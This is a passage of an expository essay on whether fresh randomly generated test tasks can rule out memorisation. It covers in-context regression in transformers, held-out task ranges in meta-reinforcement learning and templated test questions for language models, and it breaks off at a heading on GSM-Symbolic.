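A linear function multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight and adds the results. For a function with 20 inputs, the 20 weights form the task's parameter vector, w. The network receives a *prompt* containing several inputs x with their outputs y = w·x, followed by one more input, and has to predict the missing output. The prompt never gives w, so the network must work it out from the examples. It does so without changing its own parameters, which is why researchers call this in-context learning.

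*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the set-up. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on prompts whose weights and inputs came from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve for each coordinate). Each of the 32 million prompts had a new weight vector. Given 40 examples of a new function, the trained network had a squared error of 0.0006, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, makes no error once it has 20 examples.

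Garg and colleagues also checked whether memory could explain the network's performance. A 20-dimensional vector would not repeat exactly, so they calculated how well the network could do by using a similar one from training. Even if it always used the best of its 32 million training vectors, its error would be about 0.2. With only 10,000 different training vectors, this minimum error rose to about 0.5, but the network did nearly as well as it had with 32 million.

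That is good evidence against copying a single stored vector. But a network with a perfect memory could do better by blending several.

### Two predictors that disagree on new tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) also tested for blending in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a vector of eight weights, and each prompt had up to 16 examples, with noise of variance σ² = 0.25 added to every output. They drew a pool of M weight vectors from the Gaussian, then trained a transformer only on those vectors, with new inputs and new noise in every prompt.

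A network that knew the whole pool and made the best possible use of it would estimate the weights with a *posterior average* of the stored vectors w₁ to w_M. Each vector counts according to how well it fits the examples in the prompt. If E_i is the total squared error that vector w_i makes on those examples, then

$$\hat w_{\text{pool}} = p_1 w_1 + \dots + p_M w_M, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2} + \dots + e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}$$

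No predictor has a lower average error on prompts from the pool. But the shares p_i are positive and add up to 1, so the estimate always lies in the convex hull of the stored vectors.

A network that had learned a rule for the whole Gaussian would ignore the pool and use *ridge regression*:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is least squares with the weights shrunk slightly towards zero, which limits the influence of the noise. No predictor has a lower average error on new vectors drawn from the Gaussian.

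The simplest case has one weight and a pool of two tasks, with slopes 1 and −1. A new task has slope 0.4. Its prompt contains the examples (1, 0.4) and (2, 0.8), where the noise happened to be zero.

- Slope 1 misses the two examples by a total squared error of 1.8, and slope −1 by 9.8. The formula therefore gives slope 1 a share of over 99.9999%, and the posterior average is 1.00.
- Ridge regression gives (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8) / (1 + 4 + 0.25) = 0.38.

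For an input of 3, the correct output is 1.2. Ridge regression predicts 1.14 and the posterior average predicts 3. More examples wouldn't improve the posterior average's prediction, because they would only put more weight on slope 1.

The result reverses if the task comes from the pool. With slope 1 and the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2), the posterior average is again 1.00, which is now correct, while ridge regression gives 0.95. Training on the pool therefore favours memorisation.

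With 1,000 stored slopes, this experiment would barely distinguish the two predictors, because the pool would almost certainly contain a slope very close to 0.4 and their predictions would nearly agree. Similarly, a lookup and a real skill would both reach the arm's goals after 1,000 training goals. With eight weights, the stored vectors are much further apart.

### From 64 stored tasks to 32,768

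Raventós and colleagues varied M in powers of two, up to about a million, and trained each network on 128 million prompts. They tested each network on new prompts for the vectors in the pool and on prompts for new vectors drawn from the Gaussian. They also measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and each formula's.

With pools of up to about 64 weight vectors, the network was almost as accurate as the posterior average on the pool's own tasks, but much worse than ridge regression on new vectors. Fresh draws from a continuous distribution can therefore detect memorisation, but only if the weight vectors are fresh. New prompts for the same 64 vectors would not have revealed the problem, even though every prompt was new and its inputs and noise were continuous. This is a practical difficulty for the argument from novelty, because a test made up entirely of unseen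 inputs can still contain only memorised tasks.

As the pool grew, the network's error on new vectors approached that of ridge regression much faster than the posterior average's error did. To find the pool size at which the network's behaviour changed, Raventós and colleagues trained the networks on two or four times as many prompts from the same pool. The extra training moved the predictions away from ridge regression for pools of 1,024 to 16,384 vectors, but closer to it for pools of 32,768 or more. They called the point between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors the *task-diversity threshold*. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors.

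Raventós and colleagues ran several checks whose results suggest that larger pools did not help simply by providing closer neighbours. In one, they tested the network on vectors pointing midway between two stored ones. With a pool of 32, the network did as badly as the posterior average, so lying between two training tasks didn't make a new task easy. With a pool of 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression. In another check, they turned each stored vector into a small cloud, to imitate a network that stores the pool only approximately. Even with the best possible cloud size, predictions based on these clouds were worse on new vectors than the network's own predictions at intermediate pool sizes.

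In the most telling check, Raventós and colleagues raised the number of weights from 8 to 16 and then to 32, and the threshold roughly doubled each time. If the network had needed a stored vector close to every new one, the number of stored vectors required would have grown exponentially.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that the networks above the threshold relied on nearby stored tasks. Their success also meant a higher error on their training pool than the posterior average would have given.

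### Revisions to the threshold

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced the change in linear regression and in two other problems. (They call the new vectors out-of-distribution because they treat the finite pool as the training distribution. The pool itself came from the Gaussian, so new vectors from the Gaussian are fresh draws.) They placed each network h on a scale between the generalising predictor G and the memorising predictor S:

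$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, S)}{d(G, S)}\right)$$

where d measures how much two sets of predictions differ. A network that matches G scores 0, and one that matches S scores 1.

With medium-sized pools, networks started out closer to G and drifted towards S during training. Raventós and colleagues had seen the same drift below their threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. A network first behaves like the generalising predictor, which is simpler, and eventually switches to the memorising one, which fits the training data better. Larger pools delay the switch more than proportionally, and wider networks memorise more. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) likewise found, for sequences generated by random Markov chains, that both the network's capacity and the number of training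 tasks matter.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that extra training above the threshold only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. In their experiments, networks trained on large pools of tasks still drifted slowly towards memorisation. These experiments involved guessing the mix of balls in an urn, so they don't directly refute the regression result. Wurgaft and colleagues also accept that, with enough tasks, a network might never switch to memorisation in practice.

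Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the number of tasks is what matters. They analysed kernel machines, simpler learners with fixed features. As the amount of training data grows, these learners first predict from the average of the pool, then come close to ridge regression, and finally memorise. The middle stage is a simplified version of the last, so the learner generalises because it hasn't finished fitting its training tasks.

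According to this analysis, memorisation depends on how the pool's statistics differ from a Gaussian's. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers with pools of 256 vectors, adjusted to have the same mean and spread. On an ordinary random pool, the network came close to ridge regression and then memorised. When they reduced the pool's excess kurtosis (roughly, how much its tails differ from a Gaussian's) to 30% of its usual value, memorisation started later. When they removed it, the network kept generalising throughout training. On this account, a large random pool helps mainly because it resembles the Gaussian more closely.

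They also trained a network with fixed random features on four vectors with three weights each, chosen to have a mean of zero and equal spread in every direction. It handled new vectors almost perfectly and hadn't memorised the four after a billion prompts. Four such vectors are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and every posterior average of them lies inside it. More than 80% of new Gaussian vectors fall outside, so nearby training tasks can't explain the network's success.

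Simplified mathematical models also show a change from memorisation to generalisation. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives a sharp transition as the number of tasks grows, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a memorisation phase when there are too few training tasks. Turnbull and Simon object that linear attention can't represent the posterior average, so such models can't show a network returning to memorisation later.

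If generalisation can be temporary, a score on fresh draws applies only to the network as it was when tested. The network might fail the same test after more training on the same pool.

### Passing on fresh draws and failing elsewhere

A network that matches ridge regression on new Gaussian vectors may not match it on other vectors. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on ten-dimensional weight vectors of length 1, all within a certain angle of a fixed "pole", so that the vectors formed a cap on a sphere. Networks trained on caps of less than about 120° did well on new vectors from the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did well over the whole sphere. Both kinds of network would pass a test on fresh draws from their own cap.

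In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the larger caps left out only a small share of the possible tasks. But Goddard and colleagues also tested vectors about 175° from the pole, 55° beyond the edge of a 120° cap. Success on these vectors is good evidence of a rule that extends beyond the training region.

When the prompt contained few examples, the networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares on new vectors from their cap, because they had learned where the weights usually lie.

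Rescaling the weights can cause a much sharper failure. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened the range. The table gives the squared error for straight lines, which have two coefficients. For comparison, the last column gives the error of always answering zero, calculated from the ranges.

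| Range of coefficients | Transformer | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 4 |
| −10 to 10 | 27 | 44 |

Least squares is exact in every row. Doubling the range puts three quarters of the lines outside the training square, the same share as for the arm when its square doubles in width.

Naim and colleagues traced part of the failure to the network's last normalisation step, which caps the size of its outputs. A network trained without that step still did very well on fresh draws and badly on larger coefficients, so the cap isn't the whole explanation. They also found that, under such shifts, the network can concentrate its attention on a few examples and neglect the rest. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, found that training on a wider range extends the range a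 network can handle but makes the network less precise.

Garg and colleagues' network handled larger weights better than larger inputs. Its error rose from 0.0006 to 0.0016 when they doubled the weights and to 0.028 when they tripled them, but it rose to 0.043 with doubled inputs and 0.58 with tripled ones. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) reports a similar contrast for a simplified transformer, which handled a shift in the tasks but not in the inputs.

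*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) suggests a reason. In its mathematical model of a fully trained network with L layers and one input, the error as a share of the error from always answering zero is

$$\left(1 - \frac{s'}{s}\right)^{2L}$$

where s is the variance of the inputs in training and s′ their variance in the test. If the two are equal, the error is zero. If the variance doubles, the network does no better than always answering zero, and beyond that extra layers make it worse. The network has built the training variance into its parameters instead of estimating it from the prompt. The variance of the weights doesn't appear in the formula. Real transformers can be more forgiving, since doubling the inputs quadruples their variance and Garg and colleagues' network still had a small error. The paper also varies the inputs' covariance from prompt to prompt in training,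 to encourage a method that doesn't depend on one particular value.

A network can sometimes handle a kind of function it never trained on. Garg and colleagues trained one on prompts generated by small neural networks, and it also learned linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. But Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves and found that it predicted either kind well but became erratic on weighted averages of the two when both contributed substantially. These averages are in the convex hull of the functions the generator can produce, so the network failed at interpolation in the hull sense.

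Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves of unusual frequency. The training frequencies averaged 1, and the chance of drawing one below 0.01 or above 5 was less than 1 in 10 million. The generator could produce any positive frequency, so these waves were all in the support of the training distribution, yet the network's predictions broke down as the frequencies became extreme. A test on 1,000 fresh draws would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any wave outside the 0.01 to 5 range.

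## Tests that hold out ranges, combinations or kinds of task

To test how a system performs on rare tasks, such as Yadlowsky and colleagues' extreme frequencies, a researcher has to choose those tasks deliberately, which requires a generator with parameters the researcher can set. Kirk and colleagues call the environments it produces controllable. The researcher can choose which values of each parameter to use in training, as well as the number of tasks. Friction, for example, might have a single value in training, a few values or a whole range, and the test values might lie inside or outside that range.

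The mildest of the resulting tests leaves a gap in the middle of a range. The most drastic holds out whole kinds of task.

### A gap inside the range

Suppose the arm's generator never puts a training goal in the middle ninth of the square, a patch about 33 centimetres on a side. The centre of the patch is then about 17 centimetres from the nearest possible training goal. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, replaying a stored movement is certain to fail for goals in about half of the patch. The test therefore detects the nearest-row table, but not a controller that blends the movements for goals on opposite sides of the gap.

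*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports several tests of this kind. In one, a simulated two-legged robot has to run at a target speed. It trains on speeds from 0 to 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5, and the test uses five speeds between 0.75 and 2.75. The middle one, 1.75, is 1.25 from the nearest training speed, which is over a third of the whole range. In another, a walking robot trains on goals that are either less than 1 unit or between 2.5 and 3 units from the centre, and all the test goals are 1.75 units from it. The robots don't receive the target speed or the goal as input, so they have to infer the task from the rewards in some initial trial runs.

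Kim and colleagues also adapted ML1, the simplest part of Meta-World. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version, in which an agent trains on 50 random positions of the object and goal for one kind of task, such as reaching or pushing, and is then tested on 50 held-out positions. Success typically means getting within a few centimetres of the goal. This tests the agent on fresh draws, but the test may be easy. If the reaching goals filled a cube 30 centimetres on a side and the tolerance were 5 centimetres, a little over half of the held-out goals would be within 5 centimetres of a training goal. The agent could reach those by repeating a movement it learned in training, though it would still have to find out by trial and error which movement to use, because ML1 also hides the goal.

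Kim and colleagues divided the goal region into an inner and an outer part. In the gap test, the agent trains on goals in the outer part and is tested on goals in the inner part. In the test beyond the range, it trains on the inner part and is tested on the outer part. The table gives success rates for five of the nine methods they compared.

| Method | Reach: fresh draws | Reach: gap | Reach: beyond | Push: fresh draws | Push: gap | Push: beyond |
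|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 97% | 56% | 48% | 94% | 78% | 55% |
| RL² | 95% | 86% | 73% | 98% | 79% | 38% |
| VariBAD | 73% | 82% | 82% | 88% | 83% | 65% |
| Amago | 71% | 93% | 43% | 87% | 98% | 83% |
| Task-Aware Virtual Training | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 92% |

MAML learns starting weights from which a network can adapt to a new task in a few training steps. RL² uses a network whose memory carries over from one attempt to the next. VariBAD keeps an estimate of what the current task is, and Amago uses a transformer.

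On fresh draws of the reaching task, MAML scored 97% and the new method 98%. When the training region had a gap, MAML scored 40 points lower than the new method. No number of fresh draws from the full region would have revealed this difference. But VariBAD and Amago both did better on the gap test than on ordinary reaching, so holding out a region doesn't always make a test harder. The inner goals may be easier to reach, and some of the figures are noisy (Amago's 71% varied by 27 points between training runs).

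The new method's success in the gap is less mysterious than it looks. During training, it represents each task t₁ to t_M by a list of numbers, z₁ to z_M, and arranges these so that tasks with similar rewards and dynamics end up close together. It then mixes them to make a "virtual task":

$$z = \alpha_1 z_1 + \dots + \alpha_M z_M, \qquad \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M = 1$$

A second network generates the rewards and state changes for this virtual task, and the agent practises on them. If none of the weights is negative, z lies in the convex hull of the training tasks' representations. The method also allows negative weights, which produce virtual tasks somewhat outside the hull.

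So the agent had, in effect, already practised in the gap. When Kim and colleagues removed the virtual tasks, performance dropped considerably in both environments where they tried this. The method interpolates by design, in the hull sense, and assumes that a task between two others behaves like a mixture of them. That assumption is sensible for running speeds and goal positions but would be a bad one for the ball that rolls between two walls. The comparison may also slightly favour the new method, since Kim and colleagues ran the other eight with their default settings.

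### Familiar values in new combinations

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the next design with friction and gravity. In some training tasks, friction is anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and gravity is 1. In the others, gravity is anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and friction is 1. On a graph with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training tasks form an L whose arms meet at (1, 1).

The table lists the test tasks they give as examples, with two added columns for the distance to the nearest possible training task and for friction multiplied by gravity.

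| Friction, gravity | Kirk and colleagues' label | Distance to training tasks | Friction × gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1 | interpolation | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | interpolation | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | combinatorial interpolation | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | combinatorial interpolation | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.5 | extrapolation | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| 1.1, 1.5 | extrapolation | 0.51 | 1.65 |

In *combinatorial interpolation*, the agent has seen each parameter value in training, but never in the combination used in the test. The test is meant to show whether the agent can recombine things it learned separately. Kirk and colleagues, following earlier work on language, call this ability systematicity. For example, someone who has mastered the basics of stacking blocks should be able to build a new arrangement.

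Their general definition doesn't quite fit their own examples. They say that combinatorial interpolation covers the convex hull of the training tasks, excluding the tasks themselves. The hull of the L is a triangle containing only tasks whose friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. The examples (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) add up to 1.4 and 1, so both are outside the hull. They evidently have in mind the full square that the L's two arms span, which has twice the area of the triangle.

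The difference matters because (0.5, 0.5) is fairly far from the training tasks, almost as far as (1.1, 1.5), which counts as extrapolation in both parameters. The combination can also be more unusual than either value. Suppose a robot has to push a block so that it slides along a level table and stops on a mark. In suitable units, the block slows down at a rate equal to friction times gravity. In training, this rate was always between 0.5 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25, so the block slides twice as far as it ever did in training after the same push. By contrast, friction of 1.25 with gravity of 0.6 gives a rate of 0.75, which is well within the training range even though the friction value is out of range.

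There is a worse problem. A robot that had learned to add the parameters and subtract 1, instead of multiplying them, would make no mistakes in training. Writing f for friction and g for gravity, the two rules differ by

$$fg - (f + g - 1) = (1 - f)(1 - g)$$

which is zero whenever either parameter equals 1, as one of them always does on the L. The robot with the wrong rule would therefore also get a perfect score on any number of fresh draws from the L. At (0.5, 0.9) its block would stop 11% short of the mark. At (0.5, 0.5) it would calculate that the block doesn't slow down at all, and so wouldn't push it.

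Kirk and colleagues expect the test to be easier if the arms of the L are wider, so that friction and gravity vary together at least a little in training. The example only partly supports this, because at (0.9, 0.9) the two rules give rates of 0.81 and 0.80, and a robot with noisy sensors might need a lot of practice to notice the difference.

For parameters without a natural order, such as colour, a test can interpolate only by combining familiar values in new ways. No colour scheme lies halfway between "desert" and "forest" unless the designer makes one, but a robot that has handled red cubes and blue balls in training can be tested on a blue cube.

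### Values beyond the range

GoalCycle3D's tests with larger worlds and noisier experts were of this type, as were the tests of transformers on larger weights and inputs. In reinforcement learning, an early systematic attempt came from Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took six standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a one-legged robot hop, and created three versions of each:

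- In the default version, every physical parameter has its usual value.
- In the random version, the generator draws each parameter uniformly from an interval around that value. A pendulum whose length is normally 1, for instance, has a length between 0.75 and 1.25.
- In the extreme version, each parameter falls just outside that interval. The pendulum's length is between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5, and its mass is out of range as well.

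They then scored each algorithm separately on interpolation and extrapolation. The interpolation score is the success rate of an agent trained and tested on the random version, so it is a score on fresh draws, and "interpolation" here has the support sense. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: for agents trained on the default version and tested on the random one, trained on the default version and tested on the extreme one, and trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one.

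| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |

A2C and PPO are general-purpose algorithms, while the other two were designed to improve generalisation. EPOpt, which concentrates on the training tasks where the agent does worst, had the best interpolation score. A2C had the best extrapolation score, but its lead was small compared with the variation between runs. Packer and colleagues concluded that the general-purpose algorithms generalised better overall, and that varying the training tasks was enough for fairly good interpolation.

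Results varied widely between problems, which the averages don't show. On the cart and pole, A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 94% for extrapolation. On the hopping robot, PPO succeeded 86% of the time in the default version, but scored only 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation.

Two of the three components of the extrapolation score come from agents trained on a single fixed task, so the drop from 77% to 64% doesn't measure what A2C loses when it leaves its training range. The extreme version also moves every parameter out of range at once, so the score can't be used to tell which parameters lower performance. Kirk and colleagues note that a test becomes harder as more parameters go out of range.

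Two years later, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, kept the test fixed and changed the training range. In their simplest task, which is similar to the arm task, a point starts in the middle of a plane and has to move to a goal, and its reward depends only on its distance from the goal. The standard benchmark draws both coordinates of each training goal from −0.5 to 0.5. The researchers trained MAML on this range and three others, then tested each agent, after one step of adaptation, on a grid of goals from −2 to 2.

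The agent trained on the standard range did reasonably well, including on some goals outside it. Agents trained on ranges of ±0.3, ±1 or ±2 failed. The failure at ±2 is especially surprising because that agent had trained on the entire test region.

The experiment is better evidence that MAML was fragile in 2020 than that generalisation depends so closely on the training distribution that moving a goal slightly out of range makes it hard to reach. All five training runs converged with the standard range, but only three did with ±0.3, two with ±1 and one with ±2. These counts suggest that most of the poor results came from unstable training, with settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the standard range. Changing the range made no such difference when a walking robot had to do the same kind of task with a richer reward.

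Kim and colleagues (2025) provide a more convincing demonstration. In their pushing task, RL² tied for first place on fresh draws, with 98% success, but succeeded on 38% of goals beyond the training region, a drop of 60 percentage points. Their own method dropped only 6 points, so a suitable agent could clearly achieve these goals.

### New kinds of task

All the tests so far vary numbers or settings within one kind of task, which Yu and colleagues call *parametric variation*. The puck's position is enough to distinguish one puck-reaching task from another, but no continuous parameter turns reaching for a puck into opening a window, a difference they call *non-parametric*. They built Meta-World because most tests of agents that learn to adapt used variations such as new running directions, which they considered "a far cry" from learning something really new. They argue that an agent that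 has practised only one narrow skill has little chance of quickly learning to open a door if it has never encountered one.

Meta-World contains 50 kinds of manipulation task, all with the same simulated robot arm. In its ML10 and ML45 benchmarks, the agent trains on 10 or 45 of them and then has to adapt to five others from a small amount of experience. The positions of objects and goals also vary within each kind of task. Otherwise, an agent could memorise where the door and the drawer stand instead of learning to recognise them.

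| Method | ML10: training kinds | ML10: new kinds | ML45: training kinds | ML45: new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 14.5% | 22% |

RL² learned the 10 training kinds quite well but scored 51 points lower on the new ones. Since it also did well on held-out positions in ML1, it is the clearest example of a method that handles new instances of a familiar kind much better than new kinds.

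The ML45 figures are harder to interpret. PEARL, which infers a compact description of the task from experience, did better on new kinds of task than on the kinds it had trained on, so its generalisation gap is negative. MAML's gap is under one point. Neither had learned the training kinds properly, and the new ones may have been easier on average. With only five new kinds, a score of 40% could mean that the agent mastered two and failed completely at the other three. The figures are also averages of each method's maximum success rate, so they probably overstate how well a typical final agent from any of the three methods would do.

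Even a new kind of task shares some features with the training kinds. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training kinds that share structure with the test kinds, and they note that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look nearly the same for some starting positions. There is no agreed way to measure how far one kind of task is from another. If the tasks are goals in a square, a researcher can work out how many test goals nearly repeat training goals. The closest equivalent for "open window", after training on 45 other kinds of manipulation, would be to replay what the agent learned for each of the 45 on the window task and see whether any of it works.

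Image recognition has a similar test with a longer history. In few-shot learning, a system sees a few labelled examples from each of, say, five classes, then sorts new images into those classes. Each set of five classes is one task. The popular benchmark *mini*ImageNet provides 64 classes for training tasks and 20 different ones for test tasks.

Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, noticed that many researchers mistakenly treated such benchmarks as tests on fresh draws. A task is a set of classes, and even if the benchmark's designers split the classes at random, they didn't split those sets at random. If the training tasks were independent draws from all 84 classes, each would have about a 25% chance of avoiding all 20 test classes, and the chance that 1,000 training tasks all avoided them would be about 10⁻⁶⁰⁷.

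Here, too, an exact repeat of a task would have been rare even without the split, because the 64 training classes alone can form over 900 million five-class tasks, counting different orders of the same classes separately. The split makes the classes themselves new as well, whereas a fresh draw from the training distribution would combine five familiar classes in an unfamiliar way.

Setlur and colleagues then compared methods on both types of test. For fresh draws, they used shoe photographs, with each task imitating a shopper who likes two of 36 attributes. The table shows accuracy for two methods.

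| Method | Shoes, fresh draws (50 training tasks) | *mini*ImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 74.1% | 77.7% |

The ranking reverses, but this comparison is weak on its own because shoes and *mini*ImageNet differ in many other ways, and Prototypical Networks also led when the shoe test used new attributes. Setlur and colleagues made a better comparison within *mini*ImageNet, building fresh tasks from about 700 unused images they found for each of the 64 training classes. Prototypical Networks again led on these tasks and trailed on the new classes.

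Some training choices had opposite effects on the two tests. Always using the same few example images for each training class improved several methods' results on new classes but worsened their results on fresh draws from the training classes. A test on new classes is therefore not just a harder version of a test on fresh draws.

### Objections to the stricter tests

A researcher's choice of which part of the task space to hold out can determine the result. Packer and colleagues chose their parameter ranges by hand so that agents from the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one, so low extrapolation scores were partly a result of the benchmark's design. Drawing more test tasks from the held-out region gives no information about how the agent would have done in another region.

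Even a randomly chosen held-out set can mislead if it is small. Setlur and colleagues compared two methods whose true accuracies over 120 new classes differed by half a percentage point, repeatedly testing them on 20 of those classes picked at random. In 15% of these tests, the worse method scored higher. Another 25% overstated the better method's lead, putting it above one percentage point. When they drew 160 test classes from a pool of 552, a half-point difference between methods never reversed in 100 attempts.

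The best answer to this objection is to hold out several regions, or to report how performance changes with distance from the training range, as the GoalCycle3D team did for larger worlds. The training range is also a choice, and Mehta and colleagues point out that experimenters usually design it by hand with the target tasks in mind. A test on fresh draws therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice, made once for both training and testing.

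A more fundamental objection to tests like the sliding block is that it seems unfair to blame an agent for picking the wrong rule when two rules fit all the training tasks and disagree on the test task. Kirk and colleagues largely accept this. They write that there is "no reason to expect" standard methods to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values, and that it is easy to invent sets of tasks where nobody could do so without knowing something about the new tasks in advance. In their view, success requires prior knowledge, strong built-in assumptions or a chance to adapt during the test.

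That changes what the test measures, but the test is still useful. A failure at (0.5, 0.5) shows that the learner's assumptions don't match the physics of sliding blocks, which anybody who plans to use the robot elsewhere would want to know. The objection is also much weaker if the agent can experiment. One trial push at (0.5, 0.5) reveals how quickly the block slows down, so if the agent still pushes wrongly after that, missing information doesn't explain the failure. Meta-World's tests give the agent some experience of each new task partly for this reason.

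It's also difficult to separate a task's novelty from its difficulty. Mehta and colleagues trained a robot to run at speeds from 0 to 3. The robot improved steadily only at speeds close to zero, where the task is little more than standing still, and it did better at some easy speeds outside the training range than at harder ones inside it. It would therefore have seemed to extrapolate if the held-out speeds had all been slow, and to fail if they had all been fast.

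The remedy is to train a second agent on the held-out tasks as well, often called an oracle, and compare the two. For a distribution q of held-out tasks,

$$\text{loss from novelty} = J_q(\text{oracle}) - J_q(\pi)$$

where J_q is expected performance over q. Suppose the arm reaches 95% of goals inside its square and 60% of goals in a ring around it. If an arm that practised in both places also reaches only 65% of the goals in the ring, perhaps because many of them are at the limit of its reach, then novelty accounts for 5 of the missing 35 points.

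Kim and colleagues' oracles for their walking and running robots did well in most of the environments, so the held-out tasks were usually feasible. In three of the six environments, including the one with the gap between slow and fast speeds, their method came close to its oracle without training on the test tasks. Packer and colleagues also trained and tested agents on the extreme version, but left that score out of their three summary measures, although it would have been very useful there. Mehta and colleagues' agent with the ±2 range amounts to an oracle for their whole grid. Because it also failed on distant goals, novelty alone can't explain the other agents' failures there.

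An oracle can be a poor standard of comparison. Its training is divided among more tasks, and if that training is unstable, as MAML's was, its score will understate what is possible.

Stricter tests also make it harder to decide which version of a system to submit. With fresh draws, the researcher can choose using an extra sample from the same distribution, but with held-out classes they have to use something other than the test distribution, or the test tasks aren't really held out. Setlur and colleagues found that the usual solution, a third set of classes for validation, can be unreliable. On one benchmark, the versions chosen this way scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower on the test classes than the best available version, while competing methods often differed by less than 1.5 points.

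Finally, many systems will only face tasks like the ones they trained on. Setlur and colleagues give the example of handwriting recognition on phones, where each user is a task and new users come from the same population as the old ones. Their benchmark has about 3,500 writers, whom they divided at random into training, validation and test groups. Similarly, the designers of the shoe shop's system should want the method that does best for the next thousand ordinary customers, and a test on held-out attributes might lead them to pick a different one.

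Packer and colleagues use their random version to represent the conditions in which it is practical to collect training data, and their extreme version to represent unusual conditions that the agent never meets in training but must handle in use. For instance, a robot maker might train a hopping robot with the levels of joint friction it can produce in the laboratory, but the robot may face higher friction later if its owner never oils it.

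## Randomly generated test questions for language models

Language models train on much of the public web, and many of the questions used to test them are on the web too. A model that answers such a question correctly may only be repeating an answer from its training data. The usual precaution is to have a program write the test questions, either by filling a template with random names and numbers or by building a new puzzle from a seed.

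Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) also make the argument from novelty in *REASONING GYM*, which presents a library of over 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They write that the library removes concerns about memorisation "by ensuring that no two generated instances are identical". But the puzzles are built mostly from words and whole numbers, so repeats are possible, and likely for the simplest puzzles. In one experiment, a model learns to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words. There are only 17,576 three-letter strings, so even a program that drew from all of them would probably repeat one within 160 questions.

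### Counting the variants of one question

Most templates have far more variants than that. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a question much like this one: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 190, or 3a + b, where a is Friday's number and b is Saturday's.

Suppose a template allows any whole number from 10 to 99 for a and for b, any of 100 names, and any of 20 kinds of fruit. The number of variants depends on what counts as a different question.

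| Two variants are the same if they share | Different variants |
|---|---|
| the whole text | 16,200,000 |
| both numbers | 8,100 |
| the answer | 357 |
| the formula | 1 |

If a model trains on 100,000 random variants, only about 0.6% of fresh variants repeat a training question word for word. But nearly all fresh variants use a pair of numbers that appeared in training, so a model that ignored the names and fruit could look up almost every answer. Four-digit numbers would fix this because they allow 81 million pairs.

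Stored answers are almost useless when the pair of numbers is new, because an answer to the kiwi question has to be exact and two random variants have the same answer only about 0.3% of the time. A high score on new numbers therefore rules out copying, even from the most similar training question. The same kind of test could not rule out copying for the robot arm, which could miss its goal by 5 centimetres and still succeed.

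A model that recognises the question and puts the two numbers into 3a + b will get all 16.2 million variants right, but it might still fail if Oliver picked twice as many on Sunday as on *Saturday*. A perfect score on the variants therefore doesn't show that the model has learned more than one formula. The formula it has learned is a template for a single question, though it is a real rule and works for numbers far outside the training range.

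### What happened to GSM-Symbolic

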